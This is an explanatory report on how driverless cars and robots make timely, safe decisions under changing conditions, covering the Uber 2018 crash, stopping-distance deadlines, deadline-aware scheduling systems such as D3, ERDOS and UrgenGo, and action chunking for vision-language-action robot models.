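# Timely and safe decisions by AI systems in unpredictable environments

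## What does it mean to decide in time and safely when the world is unpredictable?

An AI system such as a driverless car, a household robot or a program that defends a computer network has to choose its actions while the situation around it keeps changing. A choice can fail because it comes too late, or because it does harm, often in a situation its designers never anticipated. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that a physical system has no reload button, so its actions can't be taken back and people have to deal with the consequences.

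### A research problem from 2017

*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) calls for AI systems that make "timely and safe decisions in unpredictable environments." It illustrates the problem with a group of robots guarding an office building. When a robot breaks down, an elevator goes out of service or an intruder gets in, the group has to change its routes and plans quickly, perhaps in circumstances that none of the robots has met before.

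Most AI systems of the time learned offline from stored data and then applied a fixed model. Engineers updated the model daily, or hourly at best, while the model made decisions in a second or less. A car that came upon an oil spill would therefore rely on what its model had learned by its last update. The Berkeley group wanted continual learning, in which the car would learn in real time how other cars had just got past the spill. They put most hope in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which action to take for each observation to earn the most reward in the long run.

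Trial and error with real objects is slow and can break things. A second proposal, "simulated reality," therefore has the system keep a running simulation of its surroundings and try out the next action there first. For example, a cleaning robot that finds an unfamiliar kind of cellphone would scan its shape, test its stiffness, texture and weight with a few careful touches, and then practice the grip in simulation, where dropping the phone does no damage. The simulation must run much faster than reality to fit many such trials between one real action and the next, and it must also keep up with changes in the room.

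Stoica and colleagues proposed that a system flag inputs unlike anything in its training data and fall back on a safe default. A car might slow down and stop, or a system might hand control to a person if one is available. They also suggested training models to decline to answer when unsure, and chaining such models together. To save time on easy cases while adding caution on hard ones, a fast model would pass a question to a slower, more capable model only when it was unsure of the answer.

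Making timely decisions is a problem for computer systems research as well as for model building. *The Next Data Revolution* (Stoica, 2017) explains that "real-time" refers both to how fast a system decides and to how fast its decisions take account of changes in the world, and that there is a trade-off between the two. A system that computes every answer in advance responds almost at once, but its information may be out of date. One that starts from raw data at each request uses fresh information but responds slowly. A more accurate model does not remove this trade-off, and how severe it is depends largely on the hardware and software around the model.

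The software available in 2017 was poorly suited to making timely decisions in unpredictable environments. *Real-Time Machine Learning* (Nishihara, Moritz and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot in an unfamiliar place that tries millions of action sequences in simulation while it moves. This requires many small jobs of unequal length, with new jobs that depend on the results of earlier ones. In a small test, with software learning an Atari game through jobs of about 7 milliseconds each, the widely used framework Spark ran nine times slower than a plain program that did one job at a time, because organizing the jobs took longer than doing them. The group's prototype ran seven times faster than the plain program. It also gave programmers a command that waits only up to a set time and then collects the available results, so that one slow simulation cannot delay a decision. *Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara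 and colleagues, 2017), presented at the end of that year, describes the full system, which handled over 1.8 million jobs per second. These results measure only speed and don't show whether the resulting actions are safe.

Continual learning has been adopted less widely. *SoftModel* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a model and then keeping it fixed in service, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reports that providers of large language models update them centrally every few weeks or months. One obstacle is that test results, security reviews and outside approvals apply only to the exact version examined, so a model that changes in service loses its certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks this drawback above the computing required. Waymo's cars do not learn on the road either. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI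 For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company collects examples of poor driving from its fleet, retrains the model on better alternatives, tests it in simulation, and releases it only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo (2026) also generates artificial scenes, including tornadoes and an elephant in the road, so that the software can encounter them in simulation before any car does on the road.

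A car that encounters something new today must therefore handle it with the model it already has. The Berkeley group's less ambitious proposals, noticing the unfamiliar and having a safe default ready, thus matter more than they would if the car could learn fast enough to keep up with events.

### From sensing to action

Such a system repeats the same loop. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes this loop for automatic emergency braking: the car senses its surroundings, builds an internal picture of them, assesses the risk of a collision, and if necessary brakes without the driver's input. Driverless cars run a longer version. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, documented one such loop in unusual detail after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

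First, radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects around the car. Software tracked each object, estimated its speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other." The prediction stage then generated possible paths for each object from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For instance, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. The planning stage compared those paths with the car's intended route and changed the route if they crossed. The control stage converted the plan into steering, throttle and braking, and the loop repeated with new sensor data. Errors in one stage of such a loop affect later stages, so a planner cannot plan around a path that the prediction stage did not generate.

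*Response time* is the time from an event reaching the sensors to the system's action taking effect. It includes mechanical delays as well as computing time, so a car with a fast model and slow brakes still responds slowly. At 45 mph, a car travels two meters in every tenth of a second of delay.

The *deadline* is the latest moment at which an action is still useful or safe. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) expresses it as the condition t₂ − t₁ ≤ d, where t₁ is when sensor data arrive, t₂ is when the resulting command comes out, and d is the time allowed, which changes with the vehicle's speed. Information also becomes outdated while the system computes, so an answer that was right when the computation began can be wrong by the time it arrives. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) call this the stale state problem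 in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*.

A system can respond quickly on average and still miss some deadlines. *Tail latency* is the response time of the slowest cases, such as the slowest 1 in 100, which occur about once every ten seconds in a system that makes ten decisions a second. In *The Tail at Scale*, Dean and Barroso trace slow cases in large online services to ordinary causes, including programs competing for the same processor and background tasks running at the wrong moment. Delays are more likely when a decision depends on many components. If a decision has to wait for 20 components, and each is independently slow one time in 100, about 18% of decisions are slow.

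Designers limit the situations a system must handle by defining its *operating domain* ("operational design domain" in standards), the conditions it is built for, such as roads, weather, speeds and tasks. Uber restricted its test cars to urban and rural roads it had already mapped, excluding highways, and to speeds of no more than 45 mph. The cars could drive by day or night and in most weather, but not in heavy rain or snow. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June 2026 that a UN forum had adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. These rules also cover operating limits. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, manufacturers must describe geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

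*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can happen while a car is still within its operating domain. For example, if a new type of electric scooter becomes popular, the traffic no longer matches the training data, even though the car is still driving on mapped streets in fine weather. Rueß and Burton add that the operating domain itself can shift over time, and that nobody can write a complete specification for an open environment like public roads.

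### Three kinds of unpredictability

"Unpredictable" covers several conditions. Gansch and Adee (2023), researchers at the car-parts maker Bosch, separate them in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* by what the developers' models of the world contain.

Ordinary variation is randomness that the model already describes. For example, the driver ahead may brake gently or hard, now or in two seconds. A model with good statistics on braking cannot predict which will happen, but it can estimate the probability of each, and the planner can use those probabilities to set a suitable following distance. Gansch and Adee use the established term for this, aleatory uncertainty. More data will not remove it for a given model.

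Other events are hard to predict because they are rare and the model covers them badly. In an example from Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a vehicle suddenly cuts across three freeway lanes. The model can represent vehicles, lanes and lane changes, but its training data contain few maneuvers like this one, so the probabilities it assigns to them are unreliable. Such gaps are a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car that has just started and lacks exact values for its wheel diameters, which it needs to measure speed. It can determine them after a little driving. Gaps involving rare events take longer to close because the events must first happen or be simulated. A large fleet still meets such events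 fairly often, and Waymo reports encountering "one in a million" events every week.

The hardest events to handle are those the model cannot represent. Suppose a planner represents the road as objects, lanes and free space, and a car is on fire ahead with an open lane beside it. The model would show the open lane as clear. Because it has no category for fire, it cannot assign fire even a low probability, and the planner may not register any uncertainty. Waymo uses the example of a burning vehicle to explain why it added a vision-language model, which connects camera images with general knowledge and can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Gansch and Adee call this kind of gap in a model ontological uncertainty. They illustrate it with a universe of two planets whose orbits an observer can calculate perfectly, until a third planet that nobody knew about makes them stray.

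The distinction affects what engineers can do. Overlapping sensors and models that report their own confidence help with variation and known gaps. Gansch and Adee think these measures can hardly cope with things missing from the model, and prefer to watch systems in the field and revise them. This is sound advice for the next version of the software, but it doesn't help a car already approaching the fire. They also concede that the boundary between rare events and events missing from the model is unclear.

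Uber's software, for example, had a class for pedestrians but assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the final NTSB report, it could still predict that such a person would cross from their observed motion, as long as it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quoted a statement in investigators' documents that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," which makes a mid-block crossing sound wholly outside the model.

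### Speed and safety in a single decision

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The route and conditions were within the car's operating domain. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, and each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighboring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around her.

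The car still did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator in the driver's seat time to take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car maneuver violently to avoid dangers that did not exist. Rueß and Burton point out that wrongful emergency braking can indeed cause severe harm. But the car traveled about 60 feet during the pause. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software began only a gradual slowdown, because its rules did not allow maximum braking just to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

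The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The system's one-second pause to check for false alarms relied on an attentive person in the driver's seat. Even with an attentive driver, a longer check would have ruled out more false alarms but left less room to stop, while skipping the check would have saved a second in real emergencies but caused more unnecessary hard braking. Engineers have to consider the accuracy and speed of such a check together, because the driving situation limits how long it can take.

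*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar trade-off in computer games that do not wait for the player. Each game advanced after a language model had produced a fixed number of tokens (word fragments), whether or not the model had chosen a move. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000. In the snake game, it steered the snake into a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left. An agent that kept its thinking within each step held up under time pressure, but its score dropped from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, where it went for the nearest reward and trapped itself.

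## How fast must a decision be, and how can software keep a deadline that moves?

A driverless car's deadline depends on its speed, its brakes and how far ahead it can detect a hazard. If the car travels at speed v and takes a response time t to start braking, it covers a distance vt before it begins to slow down. At a constant braking rate a, it then needs another v²/(2a) to stop. The total stopping distance is:

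d = vt + v²/(2a)

The car avoids hitting a stationary object if d is no greater than R, the distance at which it detects the object. Setting d equal to R and solving for t gives the longest response time that is still safe, which is the deadline:

t = R/v − v/(2a)

Solving for v instead gives the highest safe speed for a given detection range and response time:

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

Driving faster shortens the deadline because the car reaches the object sooner and needs more of the remaining distance to brake. At high enough speeds the deadline is negative, so the car cannot stop in time however quickly its software responds.

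### Seeing sooner or seeing farther

More accurate vision software usually takes longer to run, but it can also recognize things farther away. Gog, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *D3*, measured both effects with a test car and a replica of a pedestrian that moved into its path. A fast object detector recognized the pedestrian at 40 meters, and a slower, more accurate one at 72 meters. Kalra (2024), in *Programming Abstractions & Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the stopping distances for both detectors and for a human driver:

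| Speed | Fast detector (sees 40 m) | Slow detector (sees 72 m) | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s (16 mph) | 7.66 m | 11.14 m | 24.65 m |
| 12 m/s (27 mph) | 21.89 m | 27.87 m | 51.02 m |
| 17 m/s (38 mph) | 43.43 m | 51.89 m | 84.69 m |

These distances correspond to a braking rate of about 3.4 m/s² and response times of roughly 0.07 seconds for the fast detector, 0.57 seconds for the slow one and 2.5 seconds for the human.

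Suppose the car is moving at 7 m/s and a pedestrian steps out 10 meters ahead. The deadline is then about 0.4 seconds. With the fast detector the car stops after 7.66 meters, but with the slow one it needs 11.14 meters and hits the pedestrian. (Gog and colleagues put the pedestrian 12 meters away, but on their own figures the slow detector would also stop the car in that distance.)

At 17 m/s the slow detector is the safer choice. With the fast one, the car needs 43.43 meters to stop, but the detector's range is only 40 meters. Making it faster would not help, since braking alone takes more than 42 meters. The slow detector detects the pedestrian at 72 meters, which leaves about 1.75 seconds to respond, and it uses only a third of that. By the formula above, the highest safe speed on an open road is about 16 m/s with the fast detector and 20 m/s with the slow one. If pedestrians may appear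 10 meters away, the fast detector allows the higher speed, about 8 m/s compared with 6.6 m/s for the slow one.

The exact numbers depend heavily on how hard the car brakes. A rate of 3.4 m/s² is moderate, and many cars can brake about twice as hard on a dry road. At that rate, the car would stop in time with either detector in both cases, and the choice between them would matter only at higher speeds or shorter distances.

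A car can also lengthen its deadline by slowing down. With a view of 40 meters and the same brakes, the deadline is about 0.5 seconds at 15 m/s and 1.6 seconds at 12 m/s. In *Research Challenges for Combined Autonomy, AI, and Real-Time Assurance*, Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues propose that vehicles adjust their pace this way when computing power runs short, for example on a crowded city street. The hard part is to keep weighing a safe speed against the planned arrival time while the car is moving.

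Steering has a deadline too, because a car that corrects its course too late can leave its lane. In a study of how image resolution and delay affect driving, Weng and Yun (2026) added delays to a driving network in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed more than 91% of its routes in every configuration. At 200 milliseconds, it completed fewer than 9% and collided in at least 83% of runs. Weng and Yun describe a "cliff" at around 150 milliseconds.

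Longer stopping distances are unlikely to explain such a sudden change, since an extra 100 milliseconds at 10 m/s adds only one meter. In these runs, the car kept applying its last command until the next one was ready, and a longer delay also meant fewer commands per second. The sudden change therefore reflects both old information and infrequent corrections. The result comes from one type of network on four simulated routes, so other cars could have a different limit.

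### Why planning for the worst case wastes computing power

Engineers of aircraft controls and other systems that must never be late usually start from the *worst-case execution time*, an upper bound on how long a piece of software can take to run. They run each task at a fixed interval and reserve enough processor time for its worst case. Under a common scheduling rule, which always runs the task with the earliest deadline first, a set of tasks fits on one processor if

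e₁/p₁ + e₂/p₂ + … + eₙ/pₙ ≤ 1

where e is a task's worst-case execution time and p is the interval between its runs. For example, a detector that needs up to 60 milliseconds and a tracker that needs up to 30, each running every 100 milliseconds, add up to 0.9 and fit. A planner that needs up to 20 milliseconds would bring the total to 1.1, so the designer would have to leave it out or choose a less accurate detector, even if all three tasks together normally take 35 milliseconds.

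In driving software, the worst case takes much longer than the normal case because running time depends on the scene. Tracking takes longer when there are more people and vehicles to follow. Some prediction methods take longer the further ahead they predict, and a faster car has to predict further ahead. The traffic-light detector in Baidu's Apollo driving system slows down when more lights are in view. In Apollo data that Gog and colleagues examined, the perception stage took at least 3.3 times as long as average in the slowest 1% of cases. Reserving that much time for every frame would leave about 70% of it unused on average, and would still be too little for the worst case.

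The hardware also makes running times vary. Most of these neural networks run on a graphics processor (GPU) that several tasks share. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UrgenGo*, found that the slow cases of one detector took 30% longer when a second detector used the same GPU, even though the first had higher priority. Attackers can also cause delays. Abdelzaher and colleagues cite work in which specially designed inputs made neural networks use up to 30 times more energy and time.

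The worst-case time is difficult to measure. In *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yano and Azumi (2026) warn that a fixed bound is too pessimistic for autonomous driving software, but that adding a margin to the longest measured time can still underestimate the true worst case.

A fixed schedule also cannot follow a deadline that changes with speed. Engineers can instead prepare several schedules in advance. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* sets the deadline as the time an accelerating vehicle would take to cover a fixed distance. For a distance of 20 meters and an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the deadline is about 1.7 seconds at 10 m/s and 0.9 seconds at 20 m/s. The study divides the range of deadlines into modes and gives each mode a schedule that meets its shortest deadline.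 Running the processor more slowly in modes with longer deadlines cut energy use by up to 46.4%.

Changing to a longer deadline caused no missed deadlines. Changing to a shorter one unavoidably adds some delay, because data already in the system pass through some tasks on the old schedule and some on the new one. Designers can calculate this delay beforehand and allow for it. Aircraft software also changes modes, but Kalra points out that a pilot triggers these changes, and only occasionally, such as between takeoff and cruising. A driverless car has to make such changes by itself, possibly every few seconds in street traffic.

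Most driving software in 2022 did not enforce deadlines. It ran on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of tools for connecting a robot's programs. A ROS component typically starts when its input arrives and runs until it finishes. This "data-driven" approach avoids reserving time that a component might not use, but one slow component delays every component that depends on it.

### How D3 and ERDOS handle a moving deadline

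Gog and colleagues designed D3 ("dynamic deadline-driven"), a method that combines the flexibility of ROS with enforced deadlines. They built an open-source system called ERDOS to run it. They also wrote Pylot, a complete set of driving software that works in simulators and on a real car.

At the start of each round, a component called the deadline policy uses information such as the car's speed and its distance from nearby objects to calculate how long the whole loop from sensor to command may take. It then divides that time among the components, using running times the developers measured beforehand. If a person appears from behind a truck, for instance, the policy might cut the total from 400 milliseconds to 200 and give the detector less time.

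Each component uses a method that fits its share of the time. The versions of Pylot's detector used in the tests take between 20 and 262 milliseconds, and the slower ones are more accurate, so ERDOS picks the slowest version that will finish in time. A component can also run a fast and an accurate version side by side and use the fast result if the accurate one isn't ready. When almost no time is left, it can reuse earlier work. For example, the planner can shift its last path to the car's current position.

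Components also need a way to avoid waiting for each other indefinitely. In ERDOS, each component sends a "watermark" when it has delivered all its data for a given moment. Pylot's planner normally waits for watermarks from both the obstacle detector and the traffic-light detector. If the traffic-light detector's next watermark does not arrive within 30 milliseconds of its last, ERDOS inserts the missing watermark, and the planner starts with only the obstacle data. It can refine the plan when the traffic-light data arrives.

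A component may still run out of time. D3 treats this as an exception, an event that interrupts a program's normal flow and starts a prepared response. ERDOS starts this response about 0.1 milliseconds after the deadline, and it quickly sends out a substitute result. The original computation can either stop or continue in the background. If it continues, the next round can use its better result instead of building on the rough one. ERDOS also notifies the components further along, so they can switch to faster methods and make up the lost time.

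If the software misses several deadlines in a row, the policy can switch the car to a simple backup mode, in which it brakes or pulls over. The car also switches to this mode if the policy misses its own deadline, since the policy is a program and can run late too.

Running a policy increased response times by less than 1% on a simulated 35 km drive. On a separate 50 km simulated drive, Pylot missed 0.6% of its overall deadlines without the prepared responses and none with them. Meeting a deadline here means only that Pylot issued a command on time. The command may still be based on an old plan or incomplete information about the road.

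### The 50-kilometer test

Gog and colleagues tested whether moving deadlines made driving safer by running Pylot through 50 km of deliberately difficult traffic in the CARLA simulator. They compared four ways of running the software. The car had 78 collisions with fixed intervals based on worst-case times, 36 with the data-driven approach, 34 with the best fixed deadline, and 25 with moving deadlines.

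The paper's main result is that moving deadlines reduced collisions by 68% compared with the worst alternative. Compared with the best fixed deadline, they reduced collisions by 26%. Most of the improvement therefore came from abandoning worst-case scheduling, which the data-driven approach also did.

The remaining gain may be larger than 26%, because the group chose the best fixed deadline after seeing how each one performed on this drive, which a designer could not do in practice. Also, only the detector adapted to the moving deadlines, because testing every combination would have taken 100 days of simulation. But the gain may also be smaller, because 34 and 25 collisions are small numbers, and if each collision were independent, a difference of nine could easily be due to chance.

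Two staged scenes show more clearly why a single fixed deadline is not enough. In one, a person walks out from behind a truck, too close for the car to stop, so it has to swerve. At 12 m/s, the car avoided the person with a fixed deadline of 200 milliseconds. With longer deadlines it hit them, and the longer the deadline, the harder the impact. The car also hit the person with the shortest deadline, 125 milliseconds, because the less accurate detector used at that setting did not recognize the person until they were 12 meters away, compared with 20 meters at the other settings.

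In the other scene, the car approaches a traffic jam in which a motorcycle is partly hidden. The slower settings did better because they recognized the motorcycle from farther away. At 10 m/s, the car stopped in time with the two longest deadlines but not with the three shortest. Only moving deadlines avoided a collision in both cases.

Moving deadlines did not help at the highest speeds. At 13 m/s, the car with moving deadlines hit the person at 8.7 m/s, slightly faster than the car with a fixed deadline of 200 milliseconds, which hit at 7.4 m/s. The group wrote a simple policy to test the machinery, and designing better ones remained an open problem. Kalra also lists further scheduling work that ERDOS would need before it could run in production vehicles.

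### Getting a usable answer early

Choosing between a few detectors leaves some time unused. When Gog and colleagues changed the deadlines every second, Pylot's detector met them but often finished early, because the next larger version would have taken too long. The planner used nearly all of its time because it runs an *anytime algorithm*, which produces a usable answer early and improves it until time runs out. When the car had to swerve, the ride was smoother with 500 milliseconds of planning than with 125.

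Neural networks can work in a similar way. Engineers divide the computation into a part that must run and optional parts that improve the result, an approach called *imprecise computation*. For example, an image classifier can have an extra output after its early layers, and the system takes the answer from there if time is short. Abdelzaher and colleagues note that this has worked for classifying images, but that it was unclear whether it would suit other tasks, such as detecting objects.

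They also report that switching between separate networks gives better results than stopping one network early. Engineers can tune each separate network for its own image size, while the early and late outputs of a single network have to share layers. But separate networks need more memory, because they must all be loaded in advance. Kalra found that loading a network can take up to 14 times as long as running it, which is far too long for a car that needs to change detectors immediately. Kalra's solution, SuperServe, uses one large network that contains many smaller ones. It switches between them in less than a millisecond and needs up to 2.6 times less memory than separate networks.

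Weng and Yun applied the same idea to image resolution. Their network shares nearly all of its parameters between two resolutions and can switch between them while driving. Lower resolution hardly affected how well the simulated car stayed in its lane, but it caused the car to miss red lights, which are small in the image. In one test, using full resolution only near traffic lights cut red-light violations from 42 to 15 compared with always using the lower resolution. The experiment gave the car the exact location of every light. A real car could get these locations from a map, but the map would not show temporary lights or a child at the curb.

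Some systems could also use computers outside the car. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests software that runs a perception network under a 100-millisecond limit and keeps adjusting how it does so as the connection to a remote computer changes. The software met the limit about as reliably as the fastest fixed setting and was substantially more accurate.

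### Dealing with the most urgent things first

Most perception software treats every part of an image the same. Abdelzaher and colleagues argue that this wastes time, since a tree at the roadside needs checking less often than a pedestrian. But the software has to know where the pedestrian is before it can prioritize that part of the image, and finding the pedestrian is the step that takes the most computation. They suggest first using a quick distance sensor to pick out objects that are close or approaching fast, then running the neural network on those parts of the image.

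Distance alone is not a reliable guide to an object's importance. Suppose a truck hides a car that is overtaking it on the far side. The car may pull out in front of the truck a minute later, so the system should keep predicting the car's movement while it is out of sight. Dropping the car from the predictions would save very little time and might leave the system unprepared when it reappeared.

UrgenGo, a system by Zhu and colleagues, sets priorities among whole tasks instead of parts of an image. It calculates each task's spare time, which is the time left before its deadline minus the time its remaining work needs. For example, a task with 40 milliseconds left that needs 30 more has 10 to spare. It should run before a task with 60 milliseconds left that needs 10 more, which has 50 to spare. UrgenGo recalculates these values as the tasks run.

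Enforcing this order on a GPU is difficult because carmakers often buy driving software from suppliers who don't share the code, and the GPU's own scheduler ignores deadlines. UrgenGo therefore intercepts the instructions that programs send to the GPU. It puts urgent work in a higher-priority queue and briefly holds back less urgent work that would get in the way. In a test with 11 chains of tasks on a self-driving bus, using data collected over two weeks on a campus, UrgenGo missed 61% fewer deadlines than a leading GPU scheduler that requires changes to the programs' code. This result does not show how many of the missed deadlines would have put anyone at risk.

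### Where timing theory and driving software still differ

These systems make missed deadlines rarer, but none comes with a proof that a car will always respond in time. Yano and Azumi, researchers at Saitama University and the driving-software company TIER IV, compared timing theory with Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. They found five gaps between the theory and the software it is supposed to describe.

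The most basic gap between theory and practice is that theory sets a deadline for each piece of work the scheduler runs, while safety depends on the whole path from sensor to brakes. Autoware uses ROS 2, which runs short functions called callbacks, and every callback can be on time even when the path as a whole is slow. A common estimate allows two intervals for each task, one to wait for its next run and one to process the data. Five tasks that each run every 50 milliseconds can therefore take half a second in total, even though none of them is late.

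That path is hard to analyze in Autoware because some callbacks wait for several inputs at once, some skip older data in a queue, and some use results from later stages of the same loop. *Work-in-Progress* (Yano and Azumi, 2024) avoids these problems by dividing the system into sections at the queues and giving each section its own deadlines. In simulations based on Autoware, its scheduler completed more runs without a missed deadline than two standard methods did. The method relies on an assumption, drawn from experience, that the car is safe if every section is on time. Designers must still set the deadlines, and the paper does not yet show how meeting them affects the response time of the whole car.

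Another gap is that theory concentrates on deadlines, while a car also needs fresh and consistent data. If a camera image and a lidar scan are taken 100 milliseconds apart, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s appears in two places 1.5 meters apart. Theory also tends to model only the main processor, although delays often come from the GPU, the memory or the connections between them.

The fourth gap is the variation in running time. Researchers have tried to replace the single worst case with a probability, such as a task exceeding its time limit no more than once in a million runs, or about once every 28 hours at ten runs a second. Yano and Azumi think such figures are misleading if they treat the scene as random. Once a car is in a crowded intersection, the number of objects is largely fixed, and every frame takes longer. Missed deadlines would then come in clusters, which is more dangerous than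 the same number spread over a day. They suggest calculating the part of the running time that depends on the scene and using probabilities only for the rest.

The last gap is between timing and safety. A missed deadline is dangerous only if the car has no safe response to it, so the analysis should include the emergency stop, which Autoware partly duplicates on separate hardware. Early detection methods set checkpoints within a task. If a task has 100 milliseconds and object detection is still running after 70, the software may already be able to predict that the remaining steps will not finish in time. The warning must come early enough to leave time to react, but warning too early causes unnecessary emergency stops. According to Yano and Azumi, researchers have studied how to predict a missed deadline, how to switch to the emergency software and how to guarantee that it runs, but nobody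 has combined these in one analysis.

The software also has to change. Timing theory generally assumes that a task sends its results when it finishes, but ROS 2 lets a program send them at any point. Its communication software also runs hidden tasks that compete for the same processors. Existing systems therefore cannot carry out many published scheduling methods as designed, so those methods have run only in simulations.

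*Beyond Planning* (2026) makes each perception deadline less critical by adding a fast control step, which takes less than half a millisecond and keeps correcting the car between perception results. When perception ran only five times a second, a car that held its last command drove very badly, much like the simulated car beyond Weng and Yun's cliff. With the fast step, the driving score barely changed, and the car drifted only slightly farther from its path. Such corrections can keep a car on course, but they rely on the last perception result, so the car can't detect a pedestrian who has just stepped out until perception runs again.

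## How can large, slow models control something that moves fast?

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its general knowledge of images and language helps the robot follow new instructions and handle unfamiliar objects, but the model can have billions of parameters and runs slowly. According to *RoboECC* (2026), real-time control needs more than 30 commands per second, while an unoptimized model produces three to five.

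Deadline scheduling isn't enough if even the fastest version of the model takes too long. Engineers can speed up the model, and *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) cites a system that runs a model 30 times a second on a single consumer graphics card. But Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that this approach can't make the delay shorter than one pass through the network, and they expect the best models to keep growing. The robot therefore has to keep moving while the model computes.

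Black and colleagues measure the delay in control steps:

d = δ/Δt, rounded down

where δ is the time the model takes to respond and Δt is the interval between motor commands. Their two-armed robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds. The model they used, π0.5, took 97 milliseconds with their method, and the network added another 10 to 20, so they put the delay at about six steps. By the time the model responds, the robot has carried out six more commands, and an object moving at half a meter per second has shifted by about 6 cm.

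### Planning several moves at once

With *action chunking*, the model outputs a sequence of moves each time it runs. π0.5 produces 50 moves, which is one second of motion. The robot typically carries out about the first 25 before the model runs again, so a model that takes a tenth of a second per run only has to run about twice a second.

In the simplest version, the robot finishes one chunk of moves, takes a new image and waits for the next chunk. These pauses slow it down and make its motion differ from the examples in the model's training data. The robot also ignores new images while it carries out a chunk, which *FASTER* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) calls a "blind spot." If the model takes time L to respond and the robot spends time E on each chunk, the reaction time to a sudden event is between L and 2L + E. The reaction is fastest when the event happens just before the robot takes an image,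 and slowest when it happens just after. If L is 0.1 seconds and E is 0.5, the robot takes between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds to react, or 0.4 on average.

Replacing chunks more often shortens the blind spot but can cause jolts, because each new chunk may follow a different plan. Suppose the old chunk moves the arm over an obstacle and the new one moves it underneath. Switching halfway would jerk the arm, and averaging the two could steer it into the obstacle.

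### Computing the next chunk during the current one

*Asynchronous inference* removes the pauses by starting the next model run before the current chunk ends. The run must finish before the queued moves run out, so its deadline is the number of moves left multiplied by the duration of each. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) calculates deadlines from 50 to 1,200 milliseconds for different models. Starting earlier allows more time, but the new chunk is based on an older image.

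Removing the pauses shortens reaction time only slightly. Lu and colleagues show that the average falls by half of L, from 0.4 to 0.35 seconds in the example above. The jolts also remain, and they get worse with longer delays, because the model has no information about how its new plan should connect to the old one.

Black and colleagues' *real-time chunking* addresses the jolts. If the delay is six steps, the robot will have made six moves from the old chunk by the time the new one arrives. The method sets the first six moves of the new chunk to match those, and the model fills in the rest, much as photo-editing software fills in a missing part of a picture to match its surroundings. The next few moves stay close to the old plan, and later ones can depart further from it in response to the new image.

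The group tested this on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding laundry, over 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time. Some attempts had an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking worked as well with the longest delay, about 16 steps, as with the shortest. A robot that paused between chunks got steadily less done as the delay grew. With either added delay, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much that the robot's protective stop cut in. Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner than the pausing robot even with the pauses left out of the count, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes.

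Most objects in these tasks stay still until the robot touches them. Lu and colleagues chose a harder test, table tennis, in which a robot that paused between chunks of moves failed to respond to incoming balls. Models of this type start from random numbers and refine the whole chunk in about ten rounds, so the first move isn't ready until the whole chunk is. FASTER finishes the first move in one round and sends it to the robot while the model refines the others. On a low-cost graphics card, this cut the average reaction time from 0.60 to 0.23 seconds for a model called X-VLA, and from 0.47 to 0.37 seconds for π0.5. FASTER scored highest at table tennis on both cards tested, although Lu and colleagues say it may make individual moves slightly less accurate.

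Real-time chunking adds computing time to every run. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) avoids this by simulating delays during training, so the model learns to continue from moves already under way. In simulation, this method did better than the original at long delays, but developers have to choose the range of delays in advance.

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compared both versions with two other methods in simulation. On a set of robot-arm tasks, simply switching to each new chunk succeeded about 61% of the time with no delay and 10–12% with a delay of 20 steps. The original real-time chunking fell from about 75% to 20%. A2C2 adds a small network that uses the newest image to adjust the next move at every control step, and its success rate fell only from about 70% to 58%.

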